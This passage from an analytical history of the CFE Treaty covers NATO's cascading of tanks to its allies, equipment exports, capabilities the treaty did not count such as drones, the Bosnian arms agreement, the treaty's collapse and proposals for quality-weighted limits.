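| Greece | 671 / 150 / 84 | 0 / 200 / 0 | 169 / 0 / 171 | – | 840 / 350 / 255 |
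| Spain | 311 / 100 / 24 | – | – | – | 311 / 100 / 24 |
| Denmark | – | 110 / 0 / 0 | – | – | 110 / 0 / 0 |
| Norway | 0 / 136 / 0 | 92 / 0 / 0 | – | – | 92 / 136 / 0 |
| Portugal | 80 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 50 / 0 | 0 / 104 / 0 | – | 80 / 154 / 0 |
| Total | 1,994 / 636 / 180 | 287 / 437 / 131 | 169 / 104 / 171 | 0 / 97 / 0 | 2,450 / 1,274 / 482 |

Greece and Turkey received about three-quarters of the transferred equipment. Koulik and Kokoski's planning table from December 1990 lists 800 tanks for Portugal, which is almost certainly a misprint for 80. Portugal's limit was 300 tanks, so it could not have kept 800 even if it had scrapped all 146 it already owned. With the figure corrected to 80, the planned transfers total 2,570 tanks, close to the number NATO delivered.

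Koulik and Kokoski's figures for national holdings and maximums also show how many tanks each recipient had to remove, assuming it kept all the transferred tanks in the treaty's area.

| Recipient | Tanks held in 1990 | Maximum | Received | Had to remove | Share of its 1990 tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 2,823 | 2,795 | 1,017 | 1,045 | 37% |
| Greece | 1,879 | 1,735 | 840 | 984 | 52% |
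| Spain | 854 | 794 | 311 | 371 | 43% |
| Denmark | 419 | 353 | 110 | 176 | 42% |
| Norway | 205 | 170 | 92 | 127 | 62% |
| Portugal | 146 | 300 | 80 | 0 | 0% |

Cascading raised the total number of tanks these six countries had to remove from 333 to 2,703. Portugal could keep its 80 without scrapping anything, so the transfers to Portugal reduced the number of tanks that NATO destroyed.

### The dispute over Greece and Turkey

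Greece and Turkey were both NATO members, but they had been in dispute over the Aegean Sea for decades. War had also broken out in Yugoslavia, and some analysts feared that it would spread south and draw the two countries in on opposite sides.

*Nato adds fuel to Balkans arms race* (Block, 1993), an article in *The Independent*, reported figures from the British American Security Information Council, a research group. By the council's count, Greece had started with 1,879 tanks and received 916 more, an increase of almost 49 percent. Turkey had started with 3,928 and received 1,057 more, an increase of almost 27 percent. British and American defence experts told Block that the two countries were apparently not destroying their old equipment as they were supposed to.

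The British government replied that the treaty still applied. Malcolm Rifkind, the defence secretary, wrote to BASIC that events in Yugoslavia gave no reason to change the programme. Baroness Chalker, a minister, told Parliament that Greece and Turkey had to fit the transfers within the treaty's limits (Hansard, 1993). Britain gave no weapons, but Block pointed out that its contributions to NATO helped pay to transport the weapons being transferred.

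BASIC's percentages overstate the likely growth, because they add the new tanks without subtracting the old ones that the recipients had to destroy. BASIC's starting figure for Turkey is 1,105 higher than the number Turkey declared under the treaty, possibly because it includes tanks in south-eastern Turkey, outside the treaty's area. Its total for deliveries to Turkey may have included tanks that had not yet arrived, since Chalker counted only 837 three months later. BASIC's total for Greece is 76 higher than the final cascading figure, which excludes 75 Leopard 1s that Germany gave Greece.

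The experts may still have been right that Greece and Turkey had kept their old tanks when Block wrote in July 1993. The first reduction deadline was four months away, so a recipient could lawfully hold both its old tanks and the new ones.

The governments were right about the final number of tanks. Every NATO member met its reduction goals by November 1995. This required Greece to have no more than 1,735 tanks in the treaty's area, including the ones it had just received, and Turkey no more than 2,795. Neither country was likely to get a higher limit, because Greece, Turkey and Norway had already divided up all 4,700 active tanks that NATO could keep on Europe's flanks.

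The critics had a better case on armoured combat vehicles, because both countries started well below their maximums. Greece had 1,641 and was allowed 2,534. It received 350 through cascading, and Germany also gave it 501 BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles from East German stocks. These would have brought it to 2,492, up 52 percent and just under its maximum. Turkey had 1,502 and was allowed 3,120. The 534 vehicles it received through cascading and 300 East German BTR-60 personnel carriers would have brought it to 2,336, up 56 percent. Neither country had to destroy any vehicles to make room, so the treaty's limits did not prevent the build-up that worried BASIC.

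The limits also did not restrict quality, even for tanks. A NATO source said in August 1992 that the programme "will significantly improve Turkey's fighting capability". Using the scores from the earlier example, Greece's total would have risen by about 37 percent while its number of tanks fell by 8 percent, and Turkey's total would have risen by 35 percent with 1 percent fewer tanks. The true gains were probably smaller, since an M-60 may not have been worth two of the tanks it replaced.

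It is less clear that the transfers gave either country an advantage over the other. American law required the president to preserve the military balance in the eastern Mediterranean, and Bowers and colleagues report that the United States and Germany carefully divided their deliveries in proportion. Bowers and colleagues still saw a risk of an arms race between two poor allies. At one point, Greece had to delay deliveries from Germany because it could not pay for the transport.

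The argument continued after the transfers ended. In 1996 the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Shares Weaponry With World, Report Says* quoted Natalie Goldring of BASIC, who said the United States had "vastly increased the ability of Greece and Turkey to fight each other". She also said the United States had sometimes given tanks away only because transporting or destroying them cost more. Marcy Agmon of RAND considered surplus weapons one of the less threatening issues in American military aid and was more worried about growing demand for advanced "smart" weapons.

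The treaty's record is compatible with both views. Its ceilings prevented the two countries from keeping all their old tanks alongside their new ones, but the national maximums were not designed to stop two NATO members from becoming better armed against each other.

### Equipment that left the treaty altogether

States could also export weapons to countries that had not signed the treaty. The US government told the Senate that a state could not meet its ceiling this way, because such exports were not a permitted method of reduction. But the treaty left items awaiting export out of the count, and Belgium, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Poland all declared some equipment under that exemption.

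The United States gave away about 3,900 tanks between 1990 and 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times. Cascading accounts for 1,994 of them, so roughly 1,900 were transferred in other ways. Those other transfers did not necessarily reduce the number of tanks in Europe, because some of the tanks may have come from depots in the United States, where the treaty had never counted them.

Germany had few plants that could dismantle its unwanted East German weapons, and it had to guard the weapons until they were gone. Exporting a weapon was often faster and cheaper than storing and destroying it, especially if the recipient paid for the transport. By November 1991, 44 countries had asked for East German equipment. Germany expected to earn about 1.5 billion marks from sales by 1997, roughly what it expected to spend on dismantling the rest.

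Finland was one of the largest customers outside the treaty. Bowers and colleagues list these deliveries of heavy weapons:

- 100 T-72 tanks in 1991 and 1992;
- 110 BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles in 1993;
- 447 artillery pieces in 1993, including 218 howitzers of the D-30 type;
- three MT-LBs, the tracked carriers that had caused so much trouble in the negotiations, in 1992.

These weapons stayed in Europe, in a country that bordered Russia, but no treaty ceiling applied to them any longer.

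Sweden, also outside the treaty, arranged to take roughly 800 MT-LBs for what Bowers and colleagues call an "extraordinarily low price". It was also to receive spare parts from 228 East German self-propelled howitzers. The low price had a commercial purpose, as Sweden was choosing a new main battle tank. In 1994 it ordered 120 new Leopard 2s from German industry for 1.2 billion marks. It took another 160 used ones from the German army on favourable terms.

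Equipment could leave the count even if it went to another country that had signed the treaty. Germany sent the United States 86 T-72s in 1991 and 1993, officially for training. American units used Soviet-built equipment to play the enemy in exercises. The T-72s no longer counted once they reached North America.

Bowers and colleagues argue that Germany used the export rules to destroy far fewer weapons than it had expected to in 1990, but exports probably explain little of the difference in its tank figures. A senior defence official said in March 1991 that Germany would have to destroy 4,500 tanks, and Germany later notified a liability of only 2,834. Its corrected data of February 1991 already implied that lower figure, because it declared 7,000 tanks and its maximum was 4,166. The official's estimate may therefore have been too high.

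Exports had a clearer effect on which weapons survived. In the last weeks before unification, East Germany's defence ministry signed a contract to sell an American arms dealer 1,200 T-55 tanks at $10,000 each and 200 T-72s at $200,000 each. The sale probably never went through, because it depended on official licences, but the prices suggest how differently a buyer might value two tanks that the treaty counted as equal. Prices reflect demand and condition as well as fighting power, so a T-72 was not necessarily 20 times as good in battle.

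These prices gave Germany good reason to sell newer weapons and scrap older ones. It destroyed T-54s and T-55s before T-72s, and old wheeled carriers before BMPs. All 140 combat aircraft it scrapped were older versions of the MiG-21. It kept 24 MiG-29s in service and held its MiG-23s and Su-22s for export or a later decision. But it did not find a buyer or a use for every newer weapon, and by the end of 1993 the army had set aside 104 T-72s as firing-range targets.

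## 1990–2026: Military capabilities the treaty never counted

The CFE Treaty did not count much of what makes a tank effective. Armies call such capabilities force multipliers. Lippert, quoting an American military manual, defines a force multiplier as a capability that "significantly increases the combat potential" of the force using it. His examples include command, communications, reconnaissance, logistics, medical care and morale. The treaty's ceilings also left out several kinds of weapon that do great damage on their own, such as warships and heavy bombers.

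### Why the ceilings covered so little

In preparing for the talks, NATO governments concentrated on equipment that the Warsaw Pact would need for an offensive, according to *Inspections and Verification*. At first they did not even want to limit aircraft, arguing that planes were not critical to seizing and holding territory. The negotiators also needed items that an inspector could find and count. These two considerations probably explain most of the omissions, although the reasons given here for the following five are partly inference:

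- **Command and communications.** A headquarters or radio network has no obvious unit to count. Two armies can own the same number of radios and differ greatly in how well they use them.
- **Airborne surveillance.** The treaty counted reconnaissance versions of armed aircraft, such as a fighter that carried cameras instead of bombs. NATO's AWACS radar planes used the airframe of an airliner and had no armed version, so they did not count.
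- **Guided munitions.** The treaty counted guns, launchers and aircraft, but not what they fired. Ammunition is easy to hide, and inspectors did not monitor factories. A rocket launcher therefore counted as one whether it fired unguided rockets or the guided kind that Ukraine has used against bridges, command centres and supply depots.
- **Air-defence missiles.** These cannot take ground, and a limit on them would have made defence harder. But they can also protect an attacker. Egypt's army crossed the Suez Canal in 1973 under the cover of such missiles.
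- **Logistics.** Armies carry fuel and ammunition on trucks much like civilian ones, so a ceiling would have been nearly impossible to check.

The treaty did not count reinforcements based outside the region because its negotiating mandate covered only Europe. Inspectors could not visit the United States, Canada or Soviet territory east of the Urals. Equipment that far away was also less useful for a surprise attack, since a mechanised brigade may need days or weeks to travel hundreds or thousands of kilometres.

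The United States could avoid much of this delay by flying soldiers to equipment already stored in Germany. The stored tanks counted towards NATO's ceiling, but the soldiers and aircraft that would come from America did not. NATO designed the treaty's storage rules partly to protect these stocks, according to the *Article IX* section of the State Department's analysis.

Strategic bombers were left to START, the American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. By July 1990 the Soviet Union seemed to accept this compromise, and it had agreed to count its medium-range Backfire bomber under the CFE Treaty. A ceiling on strategic bombers in Europe would have achieved little anyway, because some can, as Lippert points out, refuel in the air, fly almost halfway round the world, drop their bombs and return without landing.

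### Ships and precision weapons

Presenting the Pact's position in March 1989, Shevardnadze argued that naval forces mattered to the military balance in Europe. The Soviet Union believed that NATO was stronger at sea. But both alliances had agreed two months earlier on a mandate that excluded navies.

NATO had two main arguments for keeping ships out of the treaty. Much of its equipment and supplies would come from North America in a war, so it needed its navies to keep the Atlantic route open. Ships also move so easily that a limit tied to a region is hard to verify. A fully armed carrier could be in the Caribbean on the day of an inspection and off Norway within a couple of weeks.

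NATO also refused to count carrier aircraft. The carriers were based outside the treaty's area, and a limit on their planes would have implied that NATO was willing to negotiate about navies. Moscow eventually stopped demanding that they be counted, in the compromise that gave it a separate allowance for land-based naval aircraft.

Ships are fairly easy to count, but their location made them difficult to limit. Lippert thinks they would be simpler to score than many land weapons, because ships of similar size, class and age tend to have similar capabilities. The parties could also count the vertical tubes many warships use to launch missiles. A worldwide ceiling might therefore have worked, and the great powers had agreed on one for battleships in 1922, measured in tonnage.

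The argument about the Atlantic was sound, but it did not address the Soviet complaint, because a carrier that protected convoys could also launch strikes on the Soviet Union. Moscow was also about to fall behind in the weapons that the treaty did count. Ten days after the signing, Yazov, the Soviet defence minister, said that NATO would have 1.5 times as many tanks and armoured combat vehicles as the Soviet Union. He put NATO's lead in artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters at 1.3 to 1, according to Koulik and Kokoski. A better defence of excluding ships is that they could not have carried out the armoured surprise attack that the treaty was meant to prevent.

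Soviet officers had worried about precision weapons for years before the Gulf War. In 1984 the chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, warned that improvements in conventional weapons were bringing their effects closer to those of weapons of mass destruction. The coalition's guided bombs in the Gulf gave Soviet officers more reason to worry, but none of the treaty's ceilings applied to these bombs.

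Russia returned to the subject in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine. It proposed a treaty under which neither Russia nor the United States would send heavy bombers or warships to areas from which they could hit the other's territory. The draft also restricted where each could place ground-launched missiles of short and intermediate range. By then Russia had similar weapons, and its ships in the Caspian Sea had fired cruise missiles at targets in Syria in 2015. The draft limited where these weapons could go but not how many each side could have, which suits weapons whose threat depends so much on range.

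### Transport helicopters and bridge-layers

The Soviet Mi-26 transport helicopter, which some NATO countries wanted to count, shows how inspection rules could determine what the treaty limited. It can carry more than 80 soldiers, roughly as many as ten armoured personnel carriers. It was unarmed, but its critics in NATO replied that the soldiers on board "may be very well armed".

The treaty called each unit or site with treaty-limited equipment an "object of verification". The number of inspections a state had to accept each year was 10 percent of its number of objects during the reduction years and 15 percent afterwards. The Soviet Union declared 910 objects in February 1991, so it would have to accept 91 inspections a year while it was reducing its forces.

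If counting the Mi-26 had added 100 Soviet sites to the list, the Soviet Union would have had to accept 10 more inspections a year during the reductions and 15 more a year after that.

NATO might have welcomed the extra inspections, but it would probably have had to offer the same in return, because it would have been hard to justify counting the Mi-26 while exempting Western transport helicopters such as the American Chinook. NATO's members already had 1,899 objects of verification, compared with 1,507 in the eastern group, according to Koulik and Kokoski. The comparison with an armoured carrier also understated how easily a large and fairly slow helicopter can be shot down.

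States still had to report their unarmed transport helicopters, according to *Article XXII*, but they could own any number of them. A site with only transport helicopters was not an object of verification. Inspectors could ask to see an undeclared site, but the host could refuse if it gave reasonable assurance that no treaty-limited equipment was there, which would have been true of a base with only Mi-26s.

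The negotiators did limit one force multiplier, the armoured bridge-laying vehicle. It has little use as a weapon, but it lets an attacking force cross streams and gullies quickly. Any beyond each group's limit of 740 in active units had to go into the treaty's fenced storage sites. These were the holdings at the first exchange of data:

| Group | Bridge-layers held | Allowed in active units | To be stored |
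|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern group | 1,580 | 740 | 840 |
| NATO | 700 | 740 | 0 |

The Soviet Union alone had 976 bridge-layers, compared with 299 for Germany and 212 for the United States. Under the limit, the eastern group had to store more than half of its bridge-layers, while NATO could have added 40, and no country had to destroy any. Taking bridge-layers out of storage generally required 42 days' notice, as it did for tanks, so the limit mainly made a surprise attack slower to prepare.

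The limit on bridge-layers was also legally weaker than the main ceilings. Each state had a maximum for tanks, but the bridge-layer limit applied only to each group of states as a whole. If a group went over 740, the other parties had no formal way to hold a particular member responsible. The State Department said this was because bridge-layers were less important than the five main categories.

Bridge-layers were probably easier to include than the Mi-26 because they usually served with armoured units. Inspectors could already visit those units' bases to count tanks, so counting bridge-layers too would have opened few new sites to inspection.

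### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made small drones, which the treaty never counted, central to fighting on land. "First-person-view" drones, which operators steer into targets by watching a live video feed, dominate the front. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), Valentyn Bohdanov, a Ukrainian tank platoon commander, recalls tanks fighting pitched battles earlier in the war and says such battles are now all but impossible.

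Estimates of the losses they cause vary in what they measure:

- Small drones carrying explosives account for around 80 percent of all battlefield casualties, according to the Kyiv Independent.
- At one medical facility near the city of Pokrovsk in 2025, 70 percent of injuries came from first-person-view drones attacking people along highways. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, took this figure from the Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov.
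- Ukrainian drones killed or wounded 35,000 Russian soldiers in December 2025, according to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Kabachynskyi, in *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Hit Up to 100,000 Russian Troops in Late 2025*, reports the figure.

None of these figures reliably measures the whole war. The hospital figure includes civilians and leaves out people who died before reaching treatment, and Zelenskyy's figure is one side's claim about its enemy's losses. Still, both percentages suggest that drones cause most of the casualties, at least where the fighting is heavy. They do not show what share of the destroyed tanks was destroyed by drones.

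Drones have also disrupted logistics, another capability the treaty left out. One Ukrainian soldier said in July 2025 that Russian forces were hitting two or three vehicles a day on a highway near Pokrovsk, so his side had to bring up supplies on foot. A tank at the front needs far more fuel and ammunition than people can carry.

Armoured vehicles still have uses. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) reported in May that Ukraine had regained an overall advantage in drones and was bringing back limited mechanised attacks. If that is right, a tank's value now depends heavily on who has the advantage in drones, and a ceiling on tanks would be a poor guide to which side could attack.

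### Would the treaty have counted a drone?

The treaty's definition of a combat aircraft required fixed or swing wings and weapons, but not a pilot. The ceilings also applied to equipment developed after 1990. According to the State Department analysis sent with the White House letter, the definition's phrase "other weapons of destruction" was meant to cover future weapons that do not fire projectiles. The negotiators therefore expected new kinds of armament, although the treaty's reduction rules mentioned drones only as old combat aircraft turned into flying targets.

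On a plain reading of the definitions, some drones would have counted and others would not:

| Kind of drone | Closest treaty category | Under a ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Large fixed-wing drone that fires missiles, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 | Combat aircraft | Yes |
| Fixed-wing drone that dives into its target, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed | Combat aircraft, or none | Unclear |
| Small four-rotor drone with an explosive charge | Combat support helicopter, if any | Probably not |
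| Unarmed reconnaissance drone with no armed version | None | No |

The Shahed is difficult to classify because it works like a cruise missile, and the treaty did not count missiles. Small drones have rotors, so they could not have counted as combat aircraft. They probably would not have counted as attack helicopters either, because each drone is itself the weapon and does not carry guided weapons. Combat support helicopters had no ceiling, so the treaty probably would not have limited these small drones, which now cause most of the casualties.

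It is unclear whether any state ever declared a drone as a combat aircraft. If a state had left an armed drone out of its reports, it could have blocked the treaty's standing committee from adding the drone to the list, just as it could for a new kind of tank.

Even a clear definition would not have made the aircraft ceiling suitable for small drones. Each group could have 6,800 combat aircraft, which it expected to keep for decades. If Zelenskyy's figure is right and each casualty took one drone, Ukraine used more than five times that many drones in one month. Some drones drop grenades and return, but many others miss, so the true number may well have been higher. At that rate, an annual declaration of holdings would be out of date within days.

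### Proposals for a new agreement

Lippert's proposed method would still begin with the treaty's five categories, because states can mass these weapons for an offensive. It would adjust their scores for some of what the treaty missed. A tank might score higher if it could work with drones, and artillery would probably score according to its range, accuracy and explosive power. A launcher for long-range guided rockets would then be worth more than an old howitzer. He also thinks it reasonable to include all of a state's heavy bombers, wherever it keeps them.

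The method could include drones as their own category, since Lippert says it can cover any weapon system. The parties would then need to agree on a score for a weapon that may lose much of its value when the other side learns to jam it. They would also have to decide whether to limit drones in storage, monthly production or the crews that fly them.

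## 1996–2026: Newer models under old ceilings, and the end of the treaty

The treaty did not limit how many weapons a state built or how it upgraded them, so a state that had met its ceilings could keep replacing old items with better ones. According to Krause's *Post-Helsinki Conventional Arms Control* (1991), the United States originally proposed monitoring arms factories in the treaty's area, but the idea was dropped after NATO allies objected.

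The artillery category gave states the most freedom. An army could replace an old mortar with a multiple rocket launcher without changing its total. McCausland (2010), in *Conventional Arms Control and American Policy in the 21st Century*, thought that limiting only numbers gave the West a clear technological advantage.

Britain had 63 Lynx attack helicopters in 2010. By January 2017 it had 34, plus 16 of the newer Wildcats that were replacing them, according to the UK Ministry of Defence (2017). The combined count had fallen to 50, with each Wildcat counted the same as an older Lynx. Britain's total for all attack helicopters still rose by 20 percent between 2016 and 2017, mainly because it declared 45 Gazelles instead of 24. The Gazelle is a light helicopter from the 1970s, so the increase was a poor guide to any change in fighting power.

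Obsolete equipment stayed in the declarations too. Britain declared 620 aircraft and helicopters in 2017 and considered 2 percent of them, or about 12, obsolete and non-operational. Some of these may have been trainers or transport helicopters, which states had to report but which had no ceiling.

### Room under the ceilings

Keeping an obsolete item is little burden for a state with room under its ceiling, and by the late 1990s NATO had plenty of room. The table uses January 1999 figures from the Arms Control Association's *Endgame* for NATO and the three countries about to join it (Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic). The last column shows the sum of the lower national ceilings then under negotiation.

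| Category | Allowed | Held | Share used | Proposed ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 22,664 | 16,540 | 73% | 19,096 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 35,039 | 25,185 | 72% | 31,787 |
| Artillery | 21,503 | 16,403 | 76% | 19,529 |
| Combat aircraft | 7,532 | 4,587 | 61% | 7,273 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,288 | 1,367 | 60% | 2,269 |

The published totals are 64,091 items held and 89,026 allowed, although the holdings in the five categories add up to 64,082. Even the proposed ceilings would have allowed about 2,500 more tanks.

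The United States had the most room for its size, with 846 tanks in the area and a limit of 4,006. It later agreed to cut its allowance for ground equipment by more than 45 percent, and McCausland points out that it did not have to remove anything to comply.

Under its original allowance, the United States could have added 3,160 new tanks without giving up any old ones. Most of NATO no longer had to choose between old and new equipment to stay within the item limits.

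Cost was probably a tighter limit than the treaty's ceilings. Krause reports that an M-1 tank cost three times as much as an M-60 in constant dollars, and that the real price of weapons had risen about 5 percent a year on average. At that rate, a fixed budget buys half as many weapons after 14 years. Yet the US Army's index scored the M1 only 31 percent higher than the M60A1. An army at an item ceiling might still pay that price, because it cannot buy more of the cheaper tank. But the United States had chosen the M1 a decade before the treaty existed, so the treaty can't have caused the shift to fewer and better tanks.

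The limits on the northern and southern flanks still mattered to Russia because they restricted how much equipment it could keep in the North Caucasus, where it was fighting in Chechnya. The parties redrew the flank zone in 1996, but Russia still missed a June 1999 deadline for meeting the revised limits. It was within its national totals at the time but had too much equipment in the flank zone.

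The inspections also remained useful after most ceilings had stopped binding. In May 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, Russia asked to inspect NATO airbases in Italy and Hungary. NATO agreed, even though Aviano, one of the bases, was a main base for the bombing. McCausland reports that many observers thought this eased Russian concerns about American deployments.

### Krause's case for limits on quality

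Krause argued in 1991 that equal numbers would keep Europe stable only if the two sides' technology stayed roughly comparable. He cited SALT I as a precedent. This 1972 American-Soviet agreement limited launchers for long-range nuclear missiles, but it did not stop either side from making its missiles more accurate or putting several warheads on each one. Despite the limit, Americans came to fear that a Soviet first strike could destroy their land-based missiles.

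He considered this military argument the least important of his four. He also wanted to save money, move researchers into civilian work and weaken the political influence of armies in eastern Europe's new democracies. If the Czechs bought new tanks, Poland might have no military reason to worry, but the purchase could still inflame a dispute between the two countries.

His proposals became more ambitious at each stage:

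- States would exchange information on production rates and plans for replacing equipment.
- They would ban or restrict particular new weapons, or new guns, missiles and armour for existing ones.
- They would limit how many tanks and other treaty-limited items they produced.
- They would restrict the testing of some prototypes.

Krause wanted negotiators to presume that a better weapon was worse for security unless someone could show otherwise. This would have required them to agree on which weapons were destabilising. His candidates included stealth aircraft, "smart" missiles and mobile air defences, but he admitted that none was destabilising in itself and that some might be stabilising. He thought a weapon's effect depended on each side's military plans and on how its neighbours saw those plans. The parties had argued for so long over whether interceptors were offensive that they seem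 unlikely to have agreed on such a list.

Krause also conceded that verification would be extremely difficult, especially for upgrades to existing weapons. Another obstacle was that the United States relied on better technology to fight countries outside Europe, as it had just done in Iraq. He thought limits in Europe would be feasible only if advanced weapons spread slowly to the rest of the world.

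Some of the restraint Krause wanted came without an agreement, as Soviet tank production fell from 3,500 in 1988 to an expected 800 in 1991. This gives some support to a view he rejected, that weapons programmes would slow by themselves as the threat declined. His list of technologies has held up better. Graef writes that any new agreement would have to deal with long-range precision weapons and uncrewed systems. Scoring tanks by quality would not have limited either.

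### Better tanks for Bosnia under the same kind of ceiling

The 1995 Dayton agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia, required the former enemies to negotiate limits on their weapons. They signed the Agreement on Sub-Regional Arms Control in June 1996. According to *Subregional Arms Control and Conflict Prevention in the Western Balkans* (Djokic, 2025), it used the CFE Treaty's five categories and definitions, except that artillery started at calibers of 75 mm instead of 100 mm.

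The lower threshold covered more mortars, which had played a large part in the war, and light howitzers that soldiers could easily take apart. By the October 1997 deadline, the parties had eliminated nearly 6,600 heavy weapons, more than 5,700 of them artillery, according to the Arms Control Association's *Parties Complete Weapons Reductions Under Balkan Arms Control Accord*.

The ceilings roughly followed population. Within Bosnia, the Federation of Bosniaks and Croats could have 273 tanks, and the Bosnian Serbs' Republika Srpska could have 137. Republika Srpska first tried to keep weapons out of the count by assigning an improbable number to museums, bulldozing and snow-clearing. In 1997 it admitted to having about 850 more weapons that it had not declared, according to the International Crisis Group's *A Peace, or Just a Cease-Fire?* (1997).

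Meanwhile, the United States was arming the Federation through the Train and Equip programme. President Bill Clinton announced about $100 million of American equipment, including main battle tanks, in a statement printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996). The Federation received 45 American M60A3 tanks and 42 French-built AMX-30s from the United Arab Emirates. It had started with an estimated 135 tanks, so these would have brought it to 222, well under its ceiling.

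The Crisis Group judged the new equipment better than most of what the Bosnian Serbs had. It also expected Republika Srpska to keep more weapons in most categories, but this is hard to reconcile with the ceilings, because the Federation received 124 armoured personnel carriers from the United States and the Emirates, while Republika Srpska was allowed only 113 armoured combat vehicles in total.

The agreement allowed all of this. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which oversaw the negotiations, describes the parties as free to equip and train their forces within the ceilings. Critics called that freedom the agreement's fundamental shortcoming, and most of America's European allies feared that a better-equipped Federation would restart the war. James Pardew, the American official who ran the programme, replied that equipment was "only so much metal" without training,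 which the Federation's soldiers still lacked.

The Federation did not attack. Lamb, Arkin and Scudder (2014) conclude in *The Bosnian Train and Equip Program* that the programme produced rough military parity in less than two years and discouraged the Serbs from fighting again. NATO troops were also in Bosnia during that time, so it is hard to know how much the programme itself deterred the Serbs. Djokic reports that the parties were still carrying out the arms agreement in full almost 30 years later. Counting items regardless of quality suited the United States in this case, because it allowed the country to strengthen the weaker side without renegotiating the limits.

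### How the CFE Treaty ended

The CFE parties could have changed how they counted equipment when they signed an adapted treaty in Istanbul in November 1999. That treaty replaced the ceilings for the two old alliances with national and territorial ones, and required a host country's consent to station foreign forces. But it kept the same five equipment categories, according to the official text in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (2001).

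The adapted treaty never entered into force. Russia ratified it, but NATO's members refused to do so until Russia had withdrawn its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised in Istanbul. Russia denied any legal link between ratification and the withdrawals. In December 2007 it suspended the original treaty, and it stopped accepting inspections and supplying detailed data. NATO's members stopped carrying out their obligations towards Russia in 2011 but continued to observe the treaty with the other parties.

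According to Graef, Russia gave three reasons in its June 2023 notice of withdrawal: NATO had admitted new members without a corresponding change to the treaty's groups, NATO members had not ratified the adapted treaty, and they had acted against the treaty's goals, particularly by transferring weapons. Graef presumes the last complaint referred to Ukraine. By the end of the year, after Russia had left, 19 of the 29 remaining parties had given notice that they would suspend the treaty.

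None of Russia's three reasons concerned old and new tanks counting the same. Its complaint about NATO's enlargement did involve numbers, because the three countries that joined in 1999 raised the total allowed to NATO's members by 13 percent, from 78,800 items to 89,026. In 2007 Russia demanded a cut in NATO's allowance. A quality-weighted index would have had the same problem, because new members' scores would have been added to NATO's total.

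Counting items regardless of quality may have damaged the treaty more slowly. Graef argues that political disputes kept the parties from adapting the treaty to new technology, which made it less relevant. When the treaty's standing committee discussed in 2000 whether armed drones were combat aircraft, Senator Jesse Helms complained publicly to Clinton that even examining the question was "premature".

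Lippert gives the military balance more weight. He thinks Russia invaded Ukraine partly because it was dissatisfied with its balance with NATO, which arms control had failed to address. He may be right about Russia's motives, but that doesn't show that better scoring would have saved the treaty. The parties agreed on new ceilings in 1999 but could not settle their dispute over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova.

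### Lippert's scoring method

Lippert's proposed replacement gives each side a total, T, based on its equipment and its soldiers:

T = E × (100 + Em − Es) / 100 + P × (100 + Pm − Ps) / 100

E is the sum of the scores for all equipment, on a scale where an infantry soldier is worth 1 point. P is the number of personnel. Em and Es are percentages added for strengths, such as good maintenance, and subtracted for weaknesses, such as poor supply. Pm and Ps are the equivalent percentages for personnel, based on factors such as training and morale.

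Suppose an army has equipment worth 200,000 points and 50,000 soldiers worth one point each. Negotiators add 10 percent to the equipment score for good maintenance and subtract 5 percent for poor supply, which raises it to 210,000. They leave the personnel score unchanged, so the army's total is 260,000.

The method would let states trade one kind of weapon for another. In Lippert's example, Russia accepts limits of 1,500 tanks and 200 combat aircraft, and NATO accepts limits of 700 and 400. Russia would have 800 more tanks and NATO 200 more aircraft, so with equally good models on both sides, the limits would balance only if an aircraft scored four times as much as a tank.

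To illustrate how subjective the scores are, Lippert says one analyst might give Russia's T-14 tank 105 points and another 125. A limit of 157,500 points would allow 1,500 of these tanks at the lower score but only 1,260 at the higher one. The percentages could matter just as much. In the example above, one percentage point on equipment is worth 2,000 points, or 16 T-14s at the higher score. Negotiators would therefore have to negotiate the value of maintenance and supply almost as carefully as the value of tanks.

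He suggests that a neutral international organisation could monitor the balance and reassess it as forces changed. This might reduce disputes once an agreement took effect, but the parties would still have to accept the first set of scores.

### Proposed limits on Ukraine's forces

Russian and Ukrainian negotiators returned to item counts during the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Their unsigned draft of 15 April, the *Treaty on Permanent Neutrality and Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2022), marks where the two sides disagreed. The New York Times published it in June 2024, as Fornusek (2024) reported in *NYT publishes purported draft of Ukraine-Russia peace treaty from 2022*.

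The two sides' proposals in the table come from Euromaidan Press (2024), a Ukrainian news site, except for Russia's figure for rocket launchers. That figure and the pre-war holdings come from the Institute for the Study of War's *Fact Sheet Istanbul Protocol Draft Agreement of April 15 2022* (2025).

| Category | Ukraine before the invasion | Russia's proposed limit | Ukraine's proposed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
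| Active-duty personnel | 196,600 | 85,000 | 250,000 |
| Tanks | 858 | 342 | 800 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 2,381 | 1,029 | 2,400 |
| Artillery | 1,818 | 519 | 1,900 |
| Multiple rocket launchers | 354 | 96 | 600 |

Russia's proposed limits would have cut Ukraine's tanks by 60 percent and its artillery by 71 percent. Ukraine's proposal would have required it to give up 58 tanks and nothing else in the table.

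Unlike the CFE Treaty, the draft limited rocket launchers separately from other artillery. It also took some account of quality by restricting their range. Russia wanted Ukraine's launchers to reach no more than 40 kilometres, according to NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, while Ukraine wanted to keep launchers with a range of up to 280 kilometres. The reported limits on tanks did not take quality into account.

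In February 2025, the American envoy Steve Witkoff called the draft a "guidepost" for new negotiations. The Institute for the Study of War, which noted the remark, objected that Russia had made the draft's demands while its troops were advancing on Kyiv, before Ukraine recaptured large areas.

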